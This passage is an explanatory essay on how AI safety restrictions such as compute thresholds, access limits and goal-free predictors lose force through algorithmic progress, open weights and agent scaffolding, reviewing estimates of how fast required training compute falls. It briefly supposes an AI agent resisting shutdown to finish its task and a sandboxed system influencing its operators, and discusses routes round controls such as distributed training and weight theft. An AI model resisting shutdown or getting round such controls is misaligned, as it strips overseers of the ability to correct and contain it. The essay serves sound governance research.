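# How AI safety restrictions erode: algorithmic progress, open weights and agent scaffolding

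## Three kinds of restriction and what it means for one to erode

AI safety restrictions are rules and design choices meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Three kinds recur in the research literature. A *capability limit* restricts how capable a system may become. An *affordance restriction* limits what a system can do in the world, without limiting its capability, by restricting its tools, network access, users and the requests it will serve. *Goal removal* means building a system that predicts or explains without preferring one outcome to another.

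The danger in all three cases is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large international review of the evidence, uses that term for a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

Any of these restrictions can become ineffective without anyone breaking or abolishing it. This can happen when researchers find ways to train a model with less compute, a developer publishes a model that it used to keep on its own servers, or a programmer writes code that lets a passive model take actions.

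### Weights, compute and agents

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, called a *weight*, and training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Peter Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

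*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives the Safety Report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

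Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, trains the network on an enormous amount of text, images or other data. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, on a smaller body of data or with rewards for the outputs the trainer wants. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Fine-tuning usually changes the model's weights. Some cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and attach a small set of newly trained numbers to them, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes.

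*Inference* is running a trained model, for example to answer a question or write a program. It needs far less hardware at any one time than training does. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can then run it. A government that monitors large clusters can therefore detect the training of such a model much more easily than its use.

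A model alone takes an input and returns an output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an *agent* as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, work through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, take actions on the web or hand work to other agents.

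Much of the difference between a model and an agent can lie in ordinary software. A *scaffold*, or harness, is code around a model that feeds it observations, calls it repeatedly and carries out its outputs. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, describes such an agent as the model's weights plus a fixed text that frames the task before every call, Python code that passes the model's tool requests to the right program, and code that extracts the final answer from the model's reply. Someone other than the model's developer can write all the parts outside the weights.

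### The argument from three conditions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system needs three properties together to pose the dangers they describe: intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. They build on Max Tegmark and on a 2024 talk by David Krueger. They conclude that eliminating any one of the three properties would mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk.

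Intelligence here means knowledge and the ability to use it, which covers learning, memory and reasoning. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but still cannot act on the world.

Goal-directedness has the most exact definition. A goal-directed system prefers one state of its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities is not, but it has a preference if its makers artificially give one class twice the weight of another. Bengio and colleagues say that a language model that has only learned the statistical distribution of human text has no goal in this sense, but that later training that rewards it for answers people like typically gives it one.

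The argument for the claim considers what happens when each property is missing. A system with goals and tools but little intelligence will pursue its goals badly, and people can outwit it. A brilliant system with a goal but no way to act cannot pursue that goal. The third case, a system without goals, depends on an older argument about *instrumental goals*, which are subgoals that help with almost any larger aim, such as staying switched on or gathering resources. An AI agent could resist shutdown simply because it cannot finish its task once it is turned off. A system that favours no outcome has no larger aim for such subgoals to serve.

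This is conceptual reasoning, and Bengio and colleagues do not quantify "most". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) supports part of the claim, calling autonomy a necessary condition for loss of control. But that review groups acting, planning, tool use and the pursuit of goals together as agency, so it lends little support to the more useful half of the 2025 claim, that one can remove the goals and keep the rest.

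All three properties come in degrees, so in practice "removing" one often means reducing it. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and for redundancy their design restricts both affordances and goals.

A larger gap in the three-condition argument is that it covers loss of control but mostly not misuse. A system with no goals can still tell a user how to make a weapon, because the user supplies the goal and carries it out. A user can also add the missing property to the system itself. Bengio and colleagues say that outside code could turn their goal-free system into an agent. The three properties belong to the whole arrangement of model, scaffold and surroundings, so a restriction on one part holds only as long as nobody adds the missing property through another.

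### One restriction for each condition

A capability limit restricts a system's intelligence. Bengio and colleagues discuss this limit in the form of narrow AI, which is trained on limited data for one task, such as reading medical scans or driving a car. They think such systems might be safe to operate even as agents, but they note that several narrow systems could collude.

Proposals for governments are more often based on training compute, because a regulator can count chips and running time, whereas before training a model, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. The usual instrument is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which a law or treaty imposes duties or a ban. Barnett describes a strict form in which states ban training runs above the threshold, move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory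 onward. States also restrict research that would undermine the threshold, but let people keep running existing models.

As Barnett notes, such a cap works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and whatever developers can train below the threshold remains harmless. Both conditions depend on the state of the technology, not on the law.

The common example of an affordance restriction is a model that its developer serves only through a monitored interface. A user types a request into a web page, or a program sends one through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software call another. The model runs on the developer's servers, where filters can check both requests and answers, and the developer can refuse a request or close the account. The user receives text but never the weights. *Access limits* are affordance restrictions that a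 developer can enforce because the model runs on its own machines.

A developer can go further and sandbox the system by cutting off its internet connection or its permission to change files. Bengio and colleagues warn that even a sandboxed system has some affordances, since it still communicates with its operators and could influence them. They also don't regard a system that can act only online as tightly confined, because the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

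The clearest example of goal removal is a predictor that answers questions. Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, which takes a question X, some context and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is true. The system's model of the world determines one correct value for that probability, so a perfectly trained predictor could not choose an answer for its effect, though a real predictor only approximates the correct value.

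*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) turns the idea into a condition on training called *consequence-invariance*. A training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q) for every predictor Q and every transformation σ that reshuffles the consequences of the predictor's outputs while keeping everything else equal. In other words, J gives the predictor the same score before and after the reshuffling. Training then gets no direct signal from a prediction's effects on the world, so it doesn't directly favour predictions that steer events. The condition addresses goals but does nothing for accuracy, since a predictor that returns the same number to every question also passes the test.

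Such a predictor could still be useful alongside systems that do act. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes deploying a software patch, the predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and other controls in the surrounding system handle verification and operation.

### When a rule stays and its effect goes

Suppose a country restricts learners to motorcycles with small engines because small engines are slow. Over the years, manufacturers get more power out of the same engine size. The law has not changed and every learner obeys it, but learners now ride fast motorcycles. The rule has eroded, meaning it is still in force but no longer prevents what its makers wanted to prevent.

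Barnett uses "erosion" in this way for compute thresholds, and the idea also applies to access limits and goal removal. Erosion differs from repeal, in which a legislature raises the threshold or a company withdraws its own policy, and from disobedience, such as smuggling chips, hiding a cluster or running a secret state programme. Inspectors and penalties are the natural response to disobedience, but they achieve little against erosion, because even full compliance with an eroded restriction no longer protects anyone.

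The categories overlap in some cases. Better training methods shrink the cluster needed to train a dangerous model, and a small illegal cluster is easier to hide than a large one, so erosion makes disobedience easier. Barnett counts *distributed training*, which spreads one large run over many small clusters, as erosion. But the run is still illegal if its total compute exceeds the threshold, so it would be more exact to say that the technique weakens detection. Theft of weights begins as a crime, but once copies circulate, the developer's access limits are as ineffective as if it had published the model itself.

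Four questions make it possible to compare how the three restrictions erode.

A policy to prevent erosion would have to influence whoever triggers it, and that differs among the three kinds of restriction. A compute threshold can weaken when researchers publish a more efficient method for commercial or academic reasons unrelated to the threshold. Access limits end when someone who has the weights releases or leaks them. One user may be enough to erode the restriction on a goal-free predictor, by running it in a scaffold.

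Restrictions can erode gradually or suddenly. Algorithmic progress weakens a threshold year by year, though the estimates of its speed that Barnett cites range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Publishing a model's weights has a sudden effect, because the developer can no longer refuse requests made to the copies or shut them down. A gradual loss leaves time to notice and adjust, but a decision to publish weights has to be right before the upload.

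An estimate of how long a restriction lasts means little without a starting point, an end point and a description of who is trying to get round it. The period might start when a rule takes effect, or when the first model with a dangerous ability appears. It might end when a well-funded laboratory can get round the restriction, or only when a hobbyist with a single consumer graphics card can. The same restriction may last only a short time against the laboratory but much longer against the hobbyist.

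**Can it be reversed?** Nobody can make the world's researchers forget a published training method, but a government can lower its threshold in response, though it would then have to monitor more and smaller clusters. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse, advances in distributed training and the failure of restrictions on research as difficult to reverse, and tampering with the devices that monitor chips as reversible. These ratings are one analyst's judgements, not measurements. They also apply to the causes of erosion rather than to the restrictions themselves, so a threshold may be repairable for some years after the progress that weakened it has become permanent.

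## How fast algorithmic progress cuts the compute a capability needs

A cap on training compute limits capability less over time, because the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods and data that lowers this requirement. It includes new network designs, better settings for a training run, and cleaner or more useful training text. Most researchers who have measured it think it has been fast, but their central estimates of the yearly fall in required compute range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, and they disagree about what causes it.

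### How researchers measure it

The simplest method fixes a level of capability and tracks the least compute used to reach it over time. A researcher collects the release date, training compute and test score of many models. She picks a score and keeps each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model that did. She then plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope is the rate of progress. If the line falls by a factor of ten each year, the required compute drops tenfold a year.

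*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement by Hernandez and Brown of the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network from 2012. That compute fell 44-fold by 2019. If it fell by the same factor r each year, then r^7 = 44, so r is about 1.7. The *halving time* is 12 × log 2 / log r months, or about 15 months here. By the same formula, a 3-fold yearly fall means halving every 7.6 months, and a 60-fold fall every 2 months.

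This slope measures *catch-up progress*, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Frontier progress, which is how much better methods improve the most capable models at a given amount of compute, is harder to measure. It means asking, for example, how well a 2012 design would have performed with 2023 compute, and nobody ran that experiment. For a compute threshold, catch-up progress matters most once a model has shown a dangerous capability, because it determines how soon others can reach the same capability with less compute.

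### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year

Most later work starts from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. They relied mainly on a statistical model relating performance to a network's size, the amount of its training data and its date. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall a year, which people usually round to 3. The interval converts to a yearly fall of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, close to the 2-to-6-fold range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes from a 2024 study.

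The statistical model assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, Ho later conceded that this is clearly false. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data also widened the interval around the 3-fold estimate to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

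Progress on practical tasks is hard to track over a decade because benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, soon become too easy to separate new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both tests.

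The next step relates capability to training compute F by C = k log F + b, where k measures how much capability rises with compute and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models built at several sizes with the same recipe, and only three families qualified: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Raising b by Δb increases capability as much as multiplying compute by exp(Δb/k), so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

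The three families contain only twelve models, and the result depends heavily on which family is used. LLaMA 2 alone gives a 4-fold fall in the compute needed, while LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a 20-fold fall. Extra compute seems to improve capability less in the LLaMA 3.1 family, so more of the observed improvement is attributed to better methods. Including statistical error, the range runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figures but saw no strong reason to drop them. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9-fold.

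Aaron Scher's estimate is the highest. He published it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI. Using models released between 2023 and 2025, he fitted a trend line for each capability level to estimate how fast the required training compute fell. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold fall a year, and a mean with subjective weights was about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

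The 60-fold figure depends heavily on one of the nine levels in the average, where the slope was about 30,000-fold a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated compute. Scher notes that nobody made tenfold algorithmic progress in that week. Without this level, his weighted average falls to roughly 25-fold a year. Ho describes a more extreme case, in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month would compound to about 240 million-fold (5^12) over a year.

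### Why the estimates disagree

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, criticised Scher's method in public discussion. He thought that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B drove the result. He said their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made the models easy to beat. He wanted separate rates for catching up with such models and with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted mean fell to 44-fold. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about their influence, but he still thought the method unreliable because the slopes vary so widely and change with choices that should hardly matter.

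Scher and Shah differed less about the likely rate. Shah agreed that 3-fold is too low for catch-up progress. In September 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of about 13-fold, though he expected any number based on this index to overstate true catch-up progress.

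One of his reasons was the spread of *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They score higher than other models with the same pre-training, but each answer costs more. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Arden Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pre-training compute. To check his trend, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because it produced much more text per answer.

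Scher thinks the extra running cost matters little for catastrophic risk, and points to a study in which language models developed software exploits for about $24 per success. Shah replied that today's models are still far from catastrophic capabilities, and that running costs do matter for the tasks they can do. Either way, the gap between 3-fold and 16-fold exists partly because the 2024 estimate leaves out everything after pre-training.

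Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, widens the gap further. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities using 3% of that model's training compute. Most estimates count the small model's compute and ignore the large one's, so distillation looks like an enormous gain in efficiency. This is reasonable for measuring catch-up progress, because the large model already exists by the time anyone tries to match it, but it would be a poor guide to progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to imitate. But distillation may not explain much of the disagreement. Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main analysis, and when they put them back, the central estimate was still only about 5-fold. Companies often don't disclose which models they have distilled, so neither version of the analysis cleanly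 separates distilled models from the rest.

Developers also train models for the benchmarks. A model that has practised on questions like those in a test can match an older, larger model on that test without matching it elsewhere. Ho expects this to inflate the estimates somewhat, but not by much, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

The yearly rate at which algorithmic progress cuts compute also seems to differ between capabilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 saved versions of models to estimate the best accuracy developers could attain on six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. The researchers fitted curves to older models and tested them on newer ones. The curves still held on four benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but in mathematical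 reasoning the attainable accuracy for the same compute kept rising.

Algorithmic progress has also differed between modest capabilities and the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates methods shared across the field from those specific to particular developers. Shared progress raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold over the paper's sample period, but some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability. The compute required for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, while most of the advance at the frontier came from larger training runs. Catch-up can therefore be fast even when algorithmic progress among the most capable models is much slower.

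All the estimates rely on limited data about closed models, because leading companies seldom publish their training compute. Scher left out OpenAI's o1, which would have been among the first models at Grok 3's level, because there was no good figure for its compute. Errors in the available figures can also have a large effect. The method selects whichever model used the least compute, so a model with a badly underestimated figure will set the trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave 200-fold a year because of a couple of wrong entries in Epoch AI's database. The published estimates are also not fully independent, since Ho led two of them and Scher relied on compute figures from Ho's organisation.

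*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis of what it costs to run open-weight models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. This is only a partial check on how fast the compute needed for training falls, because a developer can lower the cost of using a model by spending more on training it.

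Ho's best guess in his 2026 newsletter, which includes post-training, is that the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He says this number might change from day to day. He is more confident that the rate is "several times" a year, partly because of comparisons between individual models. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That comparison implies a fall of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organisation's work on the subject up to September 2026, has no newer estimate of the yearly rate. The range of 3-fold to 60-fold that Barnett uses covers the main central estimates, but the error bars Ho counts run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

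These differences compound quickly. If a capability takes 10^25 FLOP today, the estimates imply the following requirements in two years:

| Estimate | Yearly fall | Halving time | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 1.4 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^23 |
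| MIRI, Scher's median | 16-fold | 3.0 months | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, Scher's expectation | 20-fold | 2.8 months | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, Scher's weighted mean | 60-fold | 2.0 months | 2.8 × 10^21 |

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithmic progress comes from a steady stream of inventions, as a constant yearly rate suggests. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two designs don't look very different.

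Gundlach and colleagues tried to attribute the gains to individual innovations. They started from the 22,000-fold total that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They measured the *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method over an old one, written f(C). Training with the new method on C/f(C) operations gives the same performance as training with the old one on C operations. If f(C) is 4, the new method needs a quarter of the compute. Earlier studies treated f as one number for each innovation, but Gundlach and colleagues allowed it to change with C.

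They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a working system at a time. They trained small *Transformers*, the network design behind almost all current language models, with modern components replaced by older ones. Then they measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach a fixed *loss*, a number that is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. They tested activation functions, the encoding of word positions, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers. Most changes made less than a 2-fold difference to the compute needed, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed.

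The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate results predict a 21.7-fold improvement over a typical model from before the Transformer, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for things they had not tested:

- 2-fold for *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text
- about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads
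- about 3-fold for better data

That brings the total to roughly 76-fold, which is 290 times too small to explain 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers without the main improvements made since 2017, each at several sizes up to 29 million weights. *LSTMs*, the leading design for language models before the Transformer arrived in 2017, read text one token at a time and carry a running memory. For each design, the researchers fitted a curve L = E + aC^(−α), where L is the loss, C is training compute and E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows.

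If two designs have the same α, the better one reduces compute by the same factor at every scale. If the new design has a larger α, its advantage grows with scale, because setting the two losses equal makes f(C) proportional to C^(1 − α_old/α_new). The modern and retro Transformers had almost the same exponent, so the improvements since 2017 act as a roughly constant multiplier. The LSTM had a clearly smaller exponent. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

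Another gain that depends on scale came from correcting how developers divide a compute budget between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing the text more slowly than the network. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. The rules give similar results at the small budgets Kaplan's team tested but diverge as budgets rise. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that by 2023 the correction was worth a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency. They don't know which rule many developers had followed, so the historical gain may have been different.

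Their reconstruction for 2023 assumes a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352-fold, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and improvements that work equally well at all scales 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, they give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The first two, whose value grows with the compute budget, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer with only 10^16 FLOP would have gained about 20-fold over the same period, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law gives over ten years.

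The yearly rate then depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, with nothing new invented after the first model. The efficiency of the series relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with size. If the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, the advantage stays at 2-fold and the yearly growth is zero.

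Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), concludes that the 8-month halving time in the 2024 work is mostly an artefact of this kind. Apart from the Transformer, he puts the gains from better learning algorithms since 2018 below 10-fold in total, or about 30% a year. He also questions a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the rate was around 4-fold a year in 2025, because he suspects some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of its computing capacity in use drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the extra output comes from the new chips.

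Byrnes says he isn't an expert, and he raised his figure after readers objected to an earlier version. One reader argued that the 2024 data include models of different sizes and dates, so a statistical analysis could in principle separate the effects of scale and time, though the results would be noisy. Another listed 15 techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including a version of the Muon optimiser, which the reader thought gave a gain of about 2-fold. A co-author of their study replied that it covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023.

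The extrapolation is a more serious weakness. According to Ho, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 352-fold figure comes from extending a fitted curve by about five orders of magnitude. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the reconstructed gain if the gap between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller, but the exact multipliers are less certain. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

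Even if the reconstruction is right, it explains the 3-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023 much better than it explains Scher's 16-fold or 60-fold estimates. His models date from 2023 onwards, when Transformers were already standard and the Chinchilla correction was public, so neither change could have greatly reduced the compute needed for a fixed capability over the next two years.

Scale-dependent progress would make a compute cap more durable in one respect. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute would deprive developers of the gains from scale-dependent methods and also make new ones harder to discover, since an idea that helps only in large runs shows little benefit in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them, so capability stagnates once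 compute stops growing. It also notes that a lasting shortage of compute could lead researchers to develop algorithms that make ever better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The rate of algorithmic progress measured while compute budgets were growing may therefore poorly predict the rate under a cap.

### How much comes from better data

Better training data is a more promising explanation for progress since 2023 than new network designs. Ho attributes most of the recent progress to data, drawing on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3's training included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum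 posts from 2008, but models aren't tested on those. Millidge therefore considers "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. Spending on data also supports this explanation. Ho mentions that Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Each run used up to 10^19 FLOP. The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the text was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For 2025 they used the recipe of the open model OLMo-2 and a much larger collection called UltraFineWeb, whose makers had trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model. Measured by average score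 on ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Together, the 2025 recipe and data saved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, compared with the 44-fold that multiplying their separate savings (12 times 3.7) would give. The combined rate is also well below 3-fold a year. Patel and Han suggest that their runs were too small to benefit from some innovations, and add that coding or problem-solving benchmarks would have given different numbers. Their experiment left out reinforcement learning, data from human experts and synthetic data, which are among the things developers have spent most on recently. It is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes in small pre-training runs, but it can't confirm or refute a 10-fold rate for complete modern models.

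A rough cost comparison is consistent with this. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, a small project by Andrej Karpathy, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold reduction might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. Excluding hardware, the reduction is 100-fold over seven years, or slightly less than 2-fold a year. This split is a guess that he did not check in detail.

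Data quality may also help explain why estimates based on benchmarks are higher than the 2024 estimate. According to Byrnes, the 2024 work scored models on how well they predict text, which better training data improves only slightly. Developers now select or write data for the sort of questions benchmarks contain, so the same improvement in data shows up there as a much larger saving in compute.

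Better data may help small models most, unlike the switch to Transformers. Patel and Han argue that a small network benefits from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, whereas a large one can tolerate a lot of poor text. Strict filtering can hurt a large model by leaving so little text that training has to repeat it many times. If they are right, developers who stay under a compute cap could still get some of the gains from better data. Data research is also well suited to automation, since an AI system could test many datasets by training small models on them.

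The gains from filtering can't continue forever, because most of the collections that Patel and Han used are selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, which contains only so much good text. Synthetic data might extend the supply, though they did not test how well it works. Much of it comes from models more capable than the ones trained on it, so this part of catch-up progress requires that someone else has already trained a stronger model. If a cap stopped the strongest models from improving, weaker models would eventually have no better models to learn from, and catch-up progress would probably slow.

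## How a training-compute threshold goes stale

Legislators can set a compute threshold well below the training compute that a dangerous capability requires today, but algorithmic progress will gradually erode that margin. How long the margin lasts depends on its size and on how fast the required compute falls.

### How long a safety margin lasts

Suppose that a dangerous capability now takes m times the threshold T to train, and that the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the capability takes mT/g^t operations. It slips under the threshold when that quantity equals T, which happens after

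t = ln(m) / ln(g) years.

If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the capability now takes 10^26, m is 10. The table applies the formula to four of the yearly rates researchers have estimated. The two right-hand columns give the lower threshold a regulator would need to keep the original margin.

| Yearly fall (g) | Time a margin of 10 lasts | Time a margin of 100 lasts | Threshold needed after one year | Threshold needed after three years |
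|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last entry, 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP, is about 13 hours of work for one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second. Nobody has shown that a rate of 60-fold a year could last three years, but even at 3-fold a year the threshold has to drop by a factor of 27 in that time.

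Each extra year requires multiplying the margin m by g, so t grows only with the logarithm of m. A government that wanted ten years at the 3-fold rate would need a margin of 3^10, or about 59,000. For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP, it would have to set the threshold near 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

The formula also needs a value for m, which nobody has for a capability that no model has shown yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why forecasting doesn't solve this. Companies use small experiments and *scaling laws*, which relate training compute to a model's loss, to predict how well a large model will do. Somebody would still have to work out which loss corresponds to a capability such as automating AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but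 algorithmic progress changes them.

Progress can also come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, which is about two years of progress at the 3-fold rate. If a jump of that size came just after a threshold took effect, a regulator who expected a smooth trend would have little warning. A tenfold margin would shrink to 1.4-fold, which would last about four months.

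### Wider access, and better models below the threshold

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model to show who benefits when training gets cheaper. Spending i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of hardware. Training with b operations gives performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. Spending i dollars therefore gives performance p = f_a(f_h(i)), which rises over time as hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

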